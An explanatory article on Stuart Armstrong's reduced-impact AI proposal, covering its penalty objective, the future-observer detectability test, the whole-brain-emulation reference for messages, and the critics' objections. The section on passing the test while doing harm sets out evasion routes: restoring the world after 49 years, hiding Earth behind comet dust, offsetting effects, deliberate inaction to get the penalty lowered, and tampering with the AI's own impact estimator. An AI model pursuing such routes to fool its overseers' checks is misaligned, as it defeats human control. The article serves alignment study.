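# Reduced-impact AI with a human or whole-brain-emulation reference for its messages

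## Reduced-impact AI and the problem of its messages

A reduced-impact AI, also called a low-impact AI, is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence whose objective rewards it for completing a task and penalizes it for making the world importantly different from how it would have been if the AI had stayed off. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, and is meant for systems much more capable than people. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed most of it. In 2015 he added a human, or a computer emulation of one, who would have written a message if the AI had not. The arrival of a message then no longer reveals that the AI was on, and the AI has a reason to send only messages that the person could plausibly have written.

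The work appeared mainly as posts on the forum LessWrong. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong set out several intuitions about what makes an impact small and asked whether anyone knew the mathematics to make them precise. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013) applied one of them to a deliberately unrealistic example, and *Reduced impact AI* (November 2013) offered a first way of getting useful answers out of such an AI. Armstrong then went on a solitary retreat sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and returned with sixteen new ideas for controlling AI, according to MIRI's *Recent AI control brainstorming by Stuart Armstrong*. *The AI, the best human advisor* introduced the human reference in July 2015. Armstrong and Levinstein gathered the material into a single paper, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), which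 they put on the preprint server arXiv in 2017.

Other alignment researchers took the problem more seriously than they took the solutions. In *Low impact*, a 2016 entry on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's suggestions "were mostly shot down", though he considered them progress compared with staring blankly at the problem.

### Why a simple goal is dangerous

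Armstrong and Levinstein start from three ordinary instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI will carry these out more or less as intended, because it can do no more than improve a production line, sort messages, or look for compounds that attack tumour cells. A very powerful AI could take over the resources of the Earth and then the other planets, which would yield far more paperclips than a better factory. It could also stop the spam by shutting down the internet, and get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

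*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses that together explain how this can happen without malice or stupidity. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so an AI does not become humane by becoming more intelligent. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on one island than one with human-like values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent is better placed to achieve its current goals if it still exists next year and still has those goals.

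Limiting an AI's goal does not remove the danger. Suppose the goal is to make ten million paperclips and no more. The usual reply, which appears in the discussion under *The AI, the best human advisor*, is that an AI can never be sure it has hit the target, so an unrestricted one would make a few trillion to be safe and then count them repeatedly. According to the same reply, minor practical restrictions might keep such an AI harmless, but the goal itself would not.

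The most natural remedy is to add exceptions to the goal, starting with "don't kill anyone" and, as the AI's reach grows, adding "don't imprison anyone", "don't cause a loss of happiness or liberty", and so on. Yudkowsky objects that which features of the world matter depends on human values, which are complicated, so the list has no simple core for an AI to learn. The list also fails as soon as the AI can produce an effect that nobody thought to forbid. An agent built to disturb fewer things of every kind might avoid such an effect anyway. If told to paint all cars pink, it would have a reason not to use nanomachines that kept replicating after the last car was pink, even if its designers had never thought about nanomachines.

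*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes research on stating goals correctly from research on "error tolerance", which aims at systems that avoid large side effects even when the stated goal is somewhat wrong. Reduced impact is attractive because it is a form of error tolerance. It rests on a bet that "few side effects" has a much simpler definition than "no bad side effects", though Yudkowsky did not think at the time that anyone yet knew how to write that definition.

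### The objective

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the following quantity to maximise:

U = u − μR

Here u is an ordinary utility function that scores performance on the task, such as the number of paperclips made or messages correctly filtered. R is the penalty function, which scores the AI's impact on the world. The number μ (the Greek letter mu) is the amount of task performance needed to offset one unit of impact.

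The designers put a ceiling on u that the AI can get close to without much difficulty. Armstrong's example from 2012 is a utility that rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Without a ceiling, a large enough pile of paperclips would outweigh any penalty. R has no ceiling, because if the penalty stopped growing at some level, an AI that had reached that level could do more damage without any further penalty.

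A commenter on the 2012 post pointed out that the ceiling on u also limits R for any plan the AI would choose. Let u run from 0 to 1, and suppose that the AI can always do nothing, with a penalty of zero. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, so the AI will prefer another plan only if its u − μR is at least 0. Since u is never more than 1, μR can be at most 1, and R at most 1/μ. With μ set to 100, no plan with an expected R above 0.01 can beat doing nothing, however many paperclips it would produce. This does not limit harms that R fails to measure.

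Choosing a safe value of μ is difficult. Designers could start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because nobody knows the right scale in advance. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and make it dangerous. However, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong observes that underestimating the AI's intelligence can lead to inaction instead of disaster, because a more intelligent AI foresees more of the consequences of each action, which raises its estimate of R and makes doing nothing look better.

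### The world in which the AI stays off

R measures impact by comparing the world with a baseline, which for Armstrong is the world in which the AI never ran. He thinks asking a running AI to imagine its own absence is likely to cause problems, so he ties the comparison to a small physical event. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. If the signal gets through, which Armstrong and Levinstein call X, the AI switches on. If the gas blocks it, which they call ¬X ("not X"), the AI stays off. Both are ordinary physical events, so an AI that understands physics can work out what would probably follow from each.

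R then depends on how much the probable futures given X differ from those given ¬X. The designers built the AI to use it, and they can make X almost certain. A failure rate of one in a million is enough, because probabilities conditional on ¬X do not depend on how likely ¬X was, provided it was possible. In practice, if the signal failed, the engineers would probably notice and try again, so the supposedly AI-free world would soon have an AI in it. Armstrong and Levinstein leave that problem to separate techniques.

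The two futures will never match exactly. Every action shifts some particles, the shifts compound, and after a while the weather is different. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter picks Alice over Bob partly because he got apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The consequence is large, yet they do not want to call the AI's impact high, because anything could have decided an election that close. Only differences that someone could have predicted should count, so the comparison is between probabilities and not between two particular histories.

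The most important measure for the human reference is the detectability test, which penalises the AI if an idealised future reasoner could tell from the state of the world that the AI had run. The same paper proposes three other measures. The first takes millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI for changing the probability of any combination of their values. The second checks that learning X makes little difference to expected value under any of a large set of utility functions. The third compares only the general shape of the two probability distributions, on the assumption that a powerful AI would confine the future to an unusually narrow range.

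Whatever the measure, a public launch would spoil the comparison. If journalists watched the AI start up, X and ¬X would lead to different headlines before it had done anything. Armstrong therefore puts the AI in a closed box or room to conceal whether it ran, although "boxing" an AI normally means confining it. In the November 2013 version, the AI can move about and has all the tools it might need for whatever it wants to do. After an hour, its mind is thoroughly overwritten and someone shakes the room vigorously. This arrangement makes it possible for the AI to leave no trace, and the penalty is supposed to motivate it to do so.

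The box therefore does not provide a second layer of protection. One commenter on the 2015 post assumed that an AI able to escape its box was already a failure. The reply was that reduced impact, if it works, controls even an AI that could escape at any time.

### The trouble with a useful answer

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* avoided the problem of the AI's output by having an antimatter bomb destroy the box, the AI and its paperclip after an hour, with no one looking, so nobody received anything. A commenter objected that if people want the paperclip, its existence changes what they do next, and if it changes nothing, there was no point in building the AI. The penalty for any useful success would therefore outweigh the reward for the task, and the AI would do best to refuse. Armstrong agreed that getting useful work out of the design was the next problem.

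By November he had a starker example, in which a comet is approaching the Earth and governments have built a laser on the moon that could vaporise it, but they lack the data to aim. They ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. A correct answer would keep the planet habitable, which is about as large an impact as an AI could have. Less important questions raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because people who learned that an AI had answered one hard question correctly would rush to build more of them and write philosophical papers about them. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that in many cases μ may have no safe setting, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large effect.

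Concealment also doesn't help once the AI sends a message. If the box stays silent under ¬X, any coherent message from it proves that the AI ran. A useful message has to be coherent, so a strict penalty forbids useful messages.

The alternative is to exempt the message. The designers name one output channel, usually a short text, and define the penalty R to exclude whatever follows from its content. R still covers every other way the AI might affect the world (a back channel), but it does not restrain the content of the message. Armstrong and Levinstein write that the exemption confines the risk to the output, "which can still be very dangerous". An AI can do little harm with two coordinates for a laser, but it can do much more with a page of advice. A design or a piece of computer code could, once somebody used it, start the process that the penalty was meant to prevent.

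Armstrong's proposed solution relies on a whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer simulation of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think and answer as that person would. A WBE is more appealing than an AI with an arbitrary goal because, as Bostrom notes, a mind copied from a human might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

The emulation goes into the box with the AI and sends a message if the AI doesn't. A coherent message therefore comes out either way, so its arrival no longer shows that the AI ran. Its content still could, if the emulation would have been very unlikely to write it. Under a strict penalty, the AI therefore does best by imitating the emulation as exactly as it can, which is safe if the emulation is, but no more useful than asking the emulation directly. To make the AI more useful, Armstrong calculates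 the penalty given that the advice succeeded (his example is investment advice). The AI can then search the messages that the emulation had some real chance of writing and send one that works. Where no emulation exists, he and Levinstein suggest that the reference process, which would supply the message if the AI were off, might be a human volunteer, a chatbot or even a random selection of internet messages.

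## Testing whether a future observer could tell that the AI had existed

The detectability test applies to AI the same reasoning we might apply to a forgotten person. Suppose someone lived in 19th-century London and no record of them survives. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine giving someone today a partial description of this person, along with all the evidence that now exists, and asking whether the person was real. If there is no way to tell, the Londoner probably had a very low impact, because the effects of their actions have been lost among everything else that happened.

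The description must not depend on trivial details. Nobody can now establish whether London had a serial killer called Jack the Ripper with exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but only because nobody counted the hairs. The test for an AI avoids this difficulty because it depends on a single physical event, whether the starting signal got through (X) or failed (¬X).

*Reduced impact AI* presents undetectability as sufficient for low impact, though critics dispute this by describing AIs that do harm and then remove the evidence. Undetectability is clearly not necessary for low impact. A Londoner whose only surviving trace is one line in a parish register is detectable, but may have had no more influence than a neighbour whose record burned.

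### The slice and its examiner

The evidence comes from a slice of the future. In Armstrong's example, the slice is the surface made up of every point 50 years from the present, in all directions, thickened to about a metre. It acts as a barrier, since nothing can get from now to a point 60 years away without crossing it. The evidence, S, is the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, with a small error in each value.

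The test can work only if the examiner's data contain errors. Armstrong assumes classical physics, in which a complete description of the world at one time fixes its past. An examiner with perfect data and enough computing power could therefore work backwards and see whether the AI had started, but a little noise in the data is enough to prevent this.

A commenter worried that the designers would have to get the noise exactly right, because too much would hide a takeover and too little would expose the AI whatever it did. Armstrong replied that the margin is wide. After 50 years, even minimal noise would obscure what had happened inside a closed box, but an AI expanding across the universe would be detectable even through a lot of noise. At the least, people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. If the designers added too little noise, the AI would conclude that it could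 not hide and would do nothing.

A human examiner would not be good enough, because a very capable AI might fool every human or leave none alive. Armstrong therefore uses a hypothetical examiner, P, an idealised reasoner that handles probabilities as the AI does but has almost unlimited memory and time. Nobody builds P or collects S. The AI uses its own limited reasoner, P′, to estimate what P would conclude.

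P′ can do this without reproducing P's calculations, much as a poor chess player can predict that a strong program will beat a beginner without knowing the moves. P′ might estimate how uncertain P would be, or how much better P would do at some task. Because P is cleverer than the AI, the AI also cannot assume a clue is safe to leave just because it could not have found the clue itself.

Another commenter objected that P sounded omniscient and so would always be certain. Armstrong answered that P has enormous computing power but only noisy data about one slice. The AI also acts on the estimate P′ makes from its own limited point of view, so a powerful P is not a problem as long as that estimate is reasonable.

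### The likelihood ratio

P assesses the evidence by comparing two probabilities:

P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

B is background knowledge about the world before the AI started. The ratio divides the probability of finding exactly this slice if the AI switched on by the probability of finding it if the AI stayed off. A ratio of 50 means the slice was 50 times as likely with the AI on. A ratio close to 1 means the slice contains little evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the AI never ran.

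The test uses this ratio instead of P's final opinion because the designers make X almost certain. If the signal fails once in a million attempts, then before looking at any evidence P will believe that the AI ran, and the ratio leaves out that prior belief. The AI also has to treat ¬X as a real possibility, so Armstrong bars it from anthropic reasoning, which here would mean concluding from its own existence that X must have happened.

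Armstrong and Levinstein's first formula uses the absolute difference between the two probabilities. The ratio works better when S is a complete record of the slice, because any one complete record is so improbable that the difference is tiny even if one probability is a million times the other.

The AI cannot calculate the ratio when it acts, because S does not exist yet and depends partly on what the AI does. For each possible action a, it instead estimates an average:

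R = E′[ P(Sᵃ | X, B) / P(Sᵃ | ¬X, B) ]

Sᵃ is the slice that would follow from action a, and E′ is the average according to P′.

This average has a minimum. Write p for the probability of a given slice in the X-world and q for its probability in the ¬X-world. An AI that is running should expect its slice to come from the X-world, so each ratio p/q gets the weight p:

expected ratio = Σ p × (p/q) = Σ p²/q = 1 + Σ (p − q)²/q

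The last step follows from expanding the square. Each term (p − q)²/q equals p²/q − 2p + q, and since the probabilities p and q each add up to 1, the terms add up to Σ p²/q − 1. This sum is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (Nishiyama and Sason, 2020) gives the same identity. No term (p − q)²/q can be negative, so the expected ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if every possible slice is exactly as likely with the AI on as with it off.

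The AI therefore cannot beat the test by planting evidence that it never ran. P's probabilities for the X-world already account for what the AI is likely to do, so evidence the AI would probably plant counts in favour of X. This assumes that P′ and P agree about what the AI would do. If P′ gave a wrong estimate of P, the AI might wrongly expect planting evidence to work.

### An observer who always finds out

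Given the whole slice, P might detect any AI, however careful, because a tiny regularity repeated across enough particles adds up to overwhelming evidence. The expected ratio would then be enormous for a cautious AI as well as for one that had conquered the planet.

Armstrong and Yudkowsky worked on a way round this in November 2013. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) describes two computers in similar shielded rooms. One runs through the digits of the number e until somebody deletes the program, and the other runs an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Even the first computer leaves some evidence, because it emits some radiation. Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence samples random data about the universe until it has 90-to-1 evidence on whether a given computer ran. The AI counts as having reduced impact if the superintelligence would need as much data to settle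 the question for the AI as for the digit program. An AI that had filled the universe with paperclips would fail quickly, because the superintelligence would find paperclips everywhere and no unprocessed iron in the planets' crusts.

Armstrong and Levinstein keep the random sampling but drop the second computer. They give P a random fraction ρ of the data in the slice and define R as the smallest ρ at which the expected ratio, or the expected inverse ratio, exceeds 10. The inverse is redundant for an AI that averages over the X-world, because its average there, Σ p × (q/p), never exceeds 1. Sason (2026), in *Relative Entropy under Ordered Chi-Squared Constraints*, gives the average as exactly 1 when the same outcomes are possible in both worlds.

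To see how R behaves, suppose that the slice consists of a million independent records, each of which reads "high" or "low". With the AI off, each record has a 0.50 chance of reading "high". With the AI on, the chance is 0.51. A "high" reading has a ratio of 0.51/0.50 = 1.02, and a "low" reading has a ratio of 0.49/0.50 = 0.98. In the X-world, one record therefore gives an average of

0.51 × 1.02 + 0.49 × 0.98 = 1.0004

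The chi-squared formula agrees, since (0.51 − 0.50)² / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.0004.

Expected ratios multiply when records are independent, so n records give 1.0004ⁿ. This reaches 10 after about 5,760 records, or 0.58% of the slice. All million records would give a ratio with 174 digits, so a test on the whole slice cannot usefully separate slight influences from large ones. The threshold of 10, which Armstrong and Levinstein admit is somewhat arbitrary, matters less than the number of records tested. Raising it to 90 roughly doubles the data needed, to about 11,250 records.

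The same calculation for AIs with weaker and stronger effects gives the following values.

| Chance of "high" with the AI on | Records needed to pass 10 | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | never (the whole slice gives 2.7) | undefined |
| 0.501 | about 576,000 | 0.58 |
| 0.51 | about 5,760 | 0.0058 |
| 0.60 | 59 | 0.00006 |

The objective U = u − μR subtracts R as a penalty, but R is large when the AI has changed almost nothing and close to zero when the AI is conspicuous. As printed, the formula would therefore reward an AI for being easy to detect. Armstrong's paperclip example shows that this is a slip, because in that example little data is needed to detect an AI with a large impact.

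R must therefore enter the objective with the opposite sign, as U = u + μR, or the designers must replace it with a penalty such as 1 − R. Either way, they need to assign R a value when the ratio never reaches 10, and R = 1 is a natural choice. R also lies between 0 and 1, while the same paper requires a penalty with no upper limit. The reciprocal 1/R comes closer to meeting this requirement. It is about 174 for the AI in the third row and 17,000 for the one in the fourth, and the designers could set the penalty to zero for an AI that never reaches the threshold.

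Even with the sign corrected, averaging the ratio itself causes another problem. Suppose an AI changes only one record out of the million, where it has an even chance of leaving a memo that describes it. If the AI had been off, the chance of such a memo appearing would have been one in a billion. When P draws a single record at random, it will almost certainly miss the memo, but the ratio on finding it is so large (500 million) that the average is about 250. R is then one millionth, which makes this AI look more intrusive than one that pushed every record in the slice from 0.50 to 0.60. This defeats the purpose of the random sample, which Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to distinguish an AI that leaves traces all over the slice from one that leaves only a few.

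Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would fix the ordering. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and rare, enormous ratios affect it much less. To reach the same threshold, P would need about 24% of the slice for the AI with the memo, but only about 115 records for the AI that changed everything. Armstrong and Levinstein reject KL divergence for comparing complete worlds. A complete world includes the starting signal, so a world with X is impossible given ¬X, and the divergence is infinite. A noisy slice from 50 years later need not include the signal, and the divergence is finite as long as anything that could appear in it with the AI on could also appear, however rarely, with the AI off.

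### Why the test alone produces an AI that does nothing

An AI with no task would only minimise the expected ratio. The lowest possible value is 1, which requires a future distributed exactly as if the AI had never started. The AI can usually get very close by staying inactive in a closed room until someone overwrites its memory. Armstrong describes the result as "a complicated way of making the AI do absolutely nothing". More precisely, the AI would try to make the future match what it would have been if it had never started, so it would have a reason to remove any traces its circuits left.

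Adding a task does not change this when the penalty weight μ is high. Subtracting 1 from the expected ratio gives doing nothing a penalty of zero, without changing which action is best. If μ is 100 and task performance u ranges from 0 to 1, any plan that beats doing nothing must again have a penalty of at most 0.01, so the expected ratio can be at most 1.01. In the slice of a million records, this would let the AI move 24 of them from 0.50 to 0.51, or all of them from 0.50 to 0.50005. Almost any answer that people remembered and acted on would have a larger effect, so the AI would stay silent unless the designers exempted its message from the test.

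The alternative is to make μ smaller, but it is very hard to guess how small. Lowering μ from 100 to 0.001 raises the limit on the expected ratio from 1.01 to 1,001, which allows a drift to 0.51 in about 17,000 records. Allowing the same drift across the whole slice would require a μ of about 1 divided by a number with 174 digits. The records in a real slice would not be independent, so these figures are not predictions, but they show how widely the right value could vary.

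### Lowering the penalty weight

Designers might still hope to find a good value by lowering μ step by step. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* sorts the AI's options into three groups: doing nothing, making a paperclip or two, and optimising the universe for paperclips. Designers would hope that the AI chooses the second option at some value of μ between those that lead to the other two.

The AI may not choose the modest plan at any value of μ, because it does so only if that plan achieves more of the task per unit of penalty than the takeover does. Suppose the modest plan shifts the records to 0.51 and scores 0.9 on the task, while the takeover shifts them to 0.60 and scores 1. If the penalty is 1 − R, the penalties are 0.994 and 0.99994, which are almost the same. The AI does nothing until μ falls to about 1, when the takeover starts to score above zero and the modest plan is still at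 about −0.09. The takeover stays ahead at all lower values of μ.

If the penalty is 1/R, it comes to 174 and 17,000 for the same plans, and the modest plan scores highest for any μ between about 0.000006 and 0.005. Whether a safe setting exists can therefore depend on how the designers turn detectability into a number, even when the AI and its options stay the same.

Engineers have the same trouble when they combine two competing criteria, such as weight and drag, into one weighted score. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 weightings on a trade-off curve whose middle bulged away from the ideal. The design with the best score was always at one end of the curve, although no design beat any of the compromises in between on both criteria. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on an interface for this kind of problem, notes that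 a weighted sum can also miss good compromises when the options come from a fixed list.

A better formula might restore the middle range in theory, but it would not help if every useful action were highly detectable, for instance because news of the AI's success spread. A modest success might then leave traces almost everywhere, as a takeover would, and their penalties could be too close for any value of μ to make the AI prefer the modest success.

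Gradual tuning also gives the AI a possible reason to wait. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* compared the procedure to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. But with gradual tuning, a refusal would lead to a better offer. If the designers lower μ every time the AI does nothing, an AI that cares about what its successors achieve could keep refusing until the penalty hardly restrained them. Armstrong had already warned in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* that an AI might deliberately do nothing so that people would set the penalty too low. He replied that his methods for blocking acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that never interact, could prevent this. The designers would still need to know that those methods had worked before they lowered μ, because an AI that was holding back would look the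 same as one stopped by the penalty.

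## How an AI could pass the test and still do harm

Even a perfectly chosen penalty weight would not prevent harm that leaves no evidence in the examiner's slice of data. A comment on *Reduced impact AI* gave a crude example. If the data come from 50 years in the future, a sufficiently advanced AI could do harm for 49 years, then spend the last year restoring everything to how it would otherwise have been.

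### Restoring the world in time

Armstrong replied that this would be much harder than it sounds, because the AI would have to fool P, which is more intelligent than the AI. It would have to return materials to where they would have been, produce the art and engineering of the missing 49 years, and create new people with false memories of having lived through those years. Escaping light would also be a problem, because light that leaves the Earth in year 10 is 40 light-years away by year 50, and nothing the AI sends after it can catch up. Mirrors around the solar system could stop the light, but then the AI would have to hide the mirrors.

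The AI therefore can't put off the hiding until the last year. It would need a screen in place from the first day, and a screen that only blocked light would itself be a clue, because in the ¬X-world the Earth would still reflect sunlight into space.

The exchange under *Reduced impact AI* also produced ways to make the test stricter. The commenter proposed a second slice at 60 years, and Armstrong suggested using everything between the two, which would force the AI to keep up the deception for a decade. Armstrong also proposed recording distant regions more precisely than the Earth's surroundings, because the escaping light would be there. The commenter warned that the data near the Earth might then be too coarse to show changes that matter to people. An earlier slice would give the AI less time, but Armstrong wanted a long wait so that traces of whatever happened in the box could fade.

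The commenter then proposed a better attack, in which the AI's coordinates for the moon laser break the comet into a dense cloud of dust that hides the Earth from the rest of the universe for 49 years. The AI could do as it liked under the dust while simulating the history that should have happened, and it would have only one planet to restore at the end. The dust would add nothing to the AI's penalty, because the designers exempt the consequences of its message. Armstrong said he would have to consider the idea further.

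Armstrong's side of the original argument is stronger. The dust cloud is a real gap, but it depends on the exempted message, and the AI would still have to rebuild a planet well enough to deceive P. An AI that wants only a thousand paperclips would also gain very little from 49 years of freedom.

### The sneeze and the hurricane

An AI might also do harm because it was trying to leave no trace. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this worry in 2012 in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where he argued with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post. They were discussing the measure that compares many unrelated variables, but the same problem arises for the detectability test. Yudkowsky predicted that such an AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the side effects of its own existence and force the world back onto its expected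 path. He thought an enormous penalty defined over the whole world would obviously lead to an AI that exerts a lot of power.

In his example, someone asks an AI whether a certain computer program ever halts. The AI answers "yes", and seeing the word makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realises this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

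Christiano shared Yudkowsky's general pessimism but thought this objection failed, because the penalty compares probabilities. Armstrong's post gave its own example of an AI that is certain it will move a hurricane but does not know where, so the probability of a hurricane in any particular place stays the same.

Christiano compared the hurricane to an XOR of a million small events, meaning that it happens if an odd number of them occur. A sneeze that changes one event always changes the outcome. But if any of the other events is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze. Slight uncertainty about many events has nearly the same effect. If the AI is 99% sure about each of n other independent events, the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by (0.99 − 0.01)ⁿ, or 0.98ⁿ. With a thousand such events, this is less than two in a billion.

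A pseudonymous user, wedrifid, objected that the sneeze in Yudkowsky's story does prevent the hurricane, and that the 50% probability exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know enough. An AI with some information about each event could tell the difference. Christiano replied that the difference would be too small to matter.

wedrifid then took chaos out of the example. This time the AI works out that a "yes" would prove a theorem, that the theorem would lead to new physics, and that the physics would lead to a new way of producing energy. It can foresee that society will change a great deal. It also reasons that refusing to answer would be even worse, because a refusal would show how important the question was. The AI then does something drastic to minimise its effect on the world. Yudkowsky liked this example and offered a smaller one, in which the answer predictably leads a researcher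 to break up with their partner and the AI moves heaven and earth to reunite them.

One step in wedrifid's story does not carry over to a box that stays silent under ¬X. In such a box, a refusal looks exactly like the AI never having run, so an AI that foresaw the trouble would say nothing. The danger is greater if the AI notices the trouble only after it has had a large effect. If its baseline is still the world in which it never acted, it has a reason to reverse the effect, whatever harm the reversal does. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, calls this the offsetting problem. Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

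In Christiano's own version, the penalty would cover only the world outside the box during the next hour. After 30 minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except a small piece of memory holding the answer, which they would read once the hour was over. The AI would then have no reason to manage what people did with the answer. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact penalty made this any safer than an AI that cares about nothing beyond the next hour, with a short output and a bomb under the computer. Christiano accepted that he had only formalised "stay in the box". He doubted that Armstrong's more ambitious version, which would let the AI do useful work in the world, was possible.

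Christiano was right about chaos, and his critics were right about consequences that an AI can foresee. But his answer relies on uncertainty, and P has almost unlimited computing power. In the classical physics that Armstrong assumes, P could use exact background knowledge to calculate the weather in both worlds, and one displaced storm would then prove that the AI had run. The background knowledge B therefore has to contain errors, just as the slice does. Without them, every action, including doing nothing, would look extremely easy to detect. In that case, as Arbital describes, an AI that is going to disturb all the air in the atmosphere anyway may as well put a hurricane where it wants one.

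Yudkowsky also objects in his entry that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the AI's knowledge with the world, since an AI might release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The detectability test handles this case because the AI can predict that more people will die, even if it can't predict who, and the extra deaths would show up in the slice.

### Harm with nothing left to find

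The comment about the 49 years also mentioned that the AI could simulate human beings without restriction. If a detailed enough simulation of a person can suffer, the AI could create and delete many suffering simulations during its hour in the box. The designers would then destroy the evidence by overwriting its memory. Armstrong answered most of the comment but not this point. The critic is right, and a stricter slice would not help, because the harm would be over before anyone opened the box. Limiting the computing power inside the box would help, but that is a separate safeguard.

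*Reduced impact AI* contains a second case, though Armstrong didn't intend it as one. He suggested that an AI might make people's deaths more pleasant in undetectable ways, as an example of useful work that would need no exemption. If that is possible, an AI with a different task could make deaths more painful and be equally hard to detect.

Effects that begin after the slice are harder to handle. The AI might leave behind a tiny machine that does nothing for 50 years and then starts to copy itself, or it might slightly change the odds of what kind of AI people build later. Either would have to be inconspicuous enough at the slice to hide in noisy data, yet reliable enough to work. The commenter who proposed a second slice thought it very unlikely that a bias could stay hidden at both dates and cause drastic changes afterwards. Another suggested that the AI could hide a message for a much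 later AI. Armstrong replied that this would require a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad anyway.

These replies are fairly convincing if P has the whole slice. They are weaker if P has only a random sample, which would probably miss a single seed, just as it would miss the stray memo in the slice of a million records. The penalty also measures only how surprising an object is, so it can't distinguish a dangerous seed from a forgotten piece of paper, whether designers average the ratio or its logarithm.

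### What happens if the AI fails to start

If the engineers might try again after a failed start, that limits how detectable any AI can be. Suppose they would try again with probability r, and the second AI would behave just as the first would have. Any slice that has probability p in the X-world then has probability at least r × p in the ¬X-world, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/r. If the engineers would try again nine times out of ten, the expected ratio is at most 1.11, even for an AI that conquers the galaxy. Armstrong and Levinstein set their threshold at 10, which no AI could exceed if the chance of a second attempt were 10% or more.

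In the worst case, which one critic worked out, every AI that the engineers might switch on would destroy the world. No single AI would then make much difference by destroying it, so each would have a low impact. If all the others would behave harmlessly, however, an AI that misbehaved would have a high impact. Both patterns are stable, and the penalty does not favour the harmless one. Delaying the second attempt doesn't solve the problem, because if the next AI would start three months later, both could build a device that goes off in the fourth month.

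The engineers could use a different kind of AI for the second attempt. The critic argued that if this other kind was safe, they should have used it from the start, and that if it would destroy the world, the reduced-impact AI would have a reason to produce the same result. But a fallback could be safe and still be too slow or too weak to replace the original, which weakens the argument. The engineers would still need to know that the fallback was safe, because the reduced-impact AI uses it as the standard for what is normal.

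Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing a related problem, which arises when two AIs share a task and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each can then reason that its own contribution changes almost nothing, although their combined effect is very large. An AI that works over several rounds could build its own backup in the first round, and in the second round the AI and its backup could both judge themselves harmless.

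Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting Armstrong's methods for blocking acausal trade, so that the AI ignores later attempts to switch it on. This would close the loophole, but the baseline would then be a world in which the engineers gave up after one failure. A successful run would probably encourage them to build more AIs, and this AI would have a reason to discourage them so that the real world matched the baseline.

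The same paper notes that people who saw the signal fail would doubt their estimate of how likely that was. Suppose the gas blocks the signal once in a million attempts, while a broken wire or sabotage stops it once in a hundred thousand. Engineers whose machine didn't start should think another cause ten times as likely as the gas. They would investigate, and the investigation would become part of the baseline. A gas that blocked the signal more often would make ¬X less strange, but more starts would fail.

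Other baselines also have problems. Naiff and Goel consider comparing the world with its state when the AI started, but this would encourage the AI to stop everyone else from changing anything. They also consider comparing it with what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on. This removes the reason to reverse past effects, but for a self-driving car entering a bend, doing nothing means a crash. They think a little reversal may be desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries should close it again.

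The critics have the stronger argument about ¬X. Armstrong's methods might fix particular cases, but the test is only as good as the designers' account of what people would do after a failure.

### An AI that calculates its own penalty

No AI can tamper with the idealised reasoner P, but the estimator P′ is part of the AI. An AI that can rewrite itself could therefore lower its estimated impact by changing P′ instead of changing its behaviour.

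A standard reply is that an AI committed to low impact will want its future versions to share the commitment, so it will not damage the estimator. Armstrong and Levinstein are rightly not fully reassured by this. The reply works if the AI uses its present estimator to judge a plan to change the estimator. If the AI instead relies on what its altered self would report, the change looks like an improvement. A small programming error could determine which method the AI uses. For instance, if P′ were defined as "the output of that box over there", the AI could modify the box. Even a good definition could leave out the stage that prepares data for P′, and the AI could then change its penalty by changing the data.

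They also cite a more general argument that an agent tends to replace any goal that is not a proper utility function. R is not a proper utility function. Armstrong planned to study what such goals become when an agent can modify itself, hoping to find a stable form of low impact.

Naiff and Goel think an AI has an even stronger incentive to tamper with its world model than with its reward signal, which is the better-known problem. A false reward gives the AI only a good score, but a false belief that its impact is low leaves it free to pursue its goals in the real world. They found little research on world-model tampering under impact penalties.

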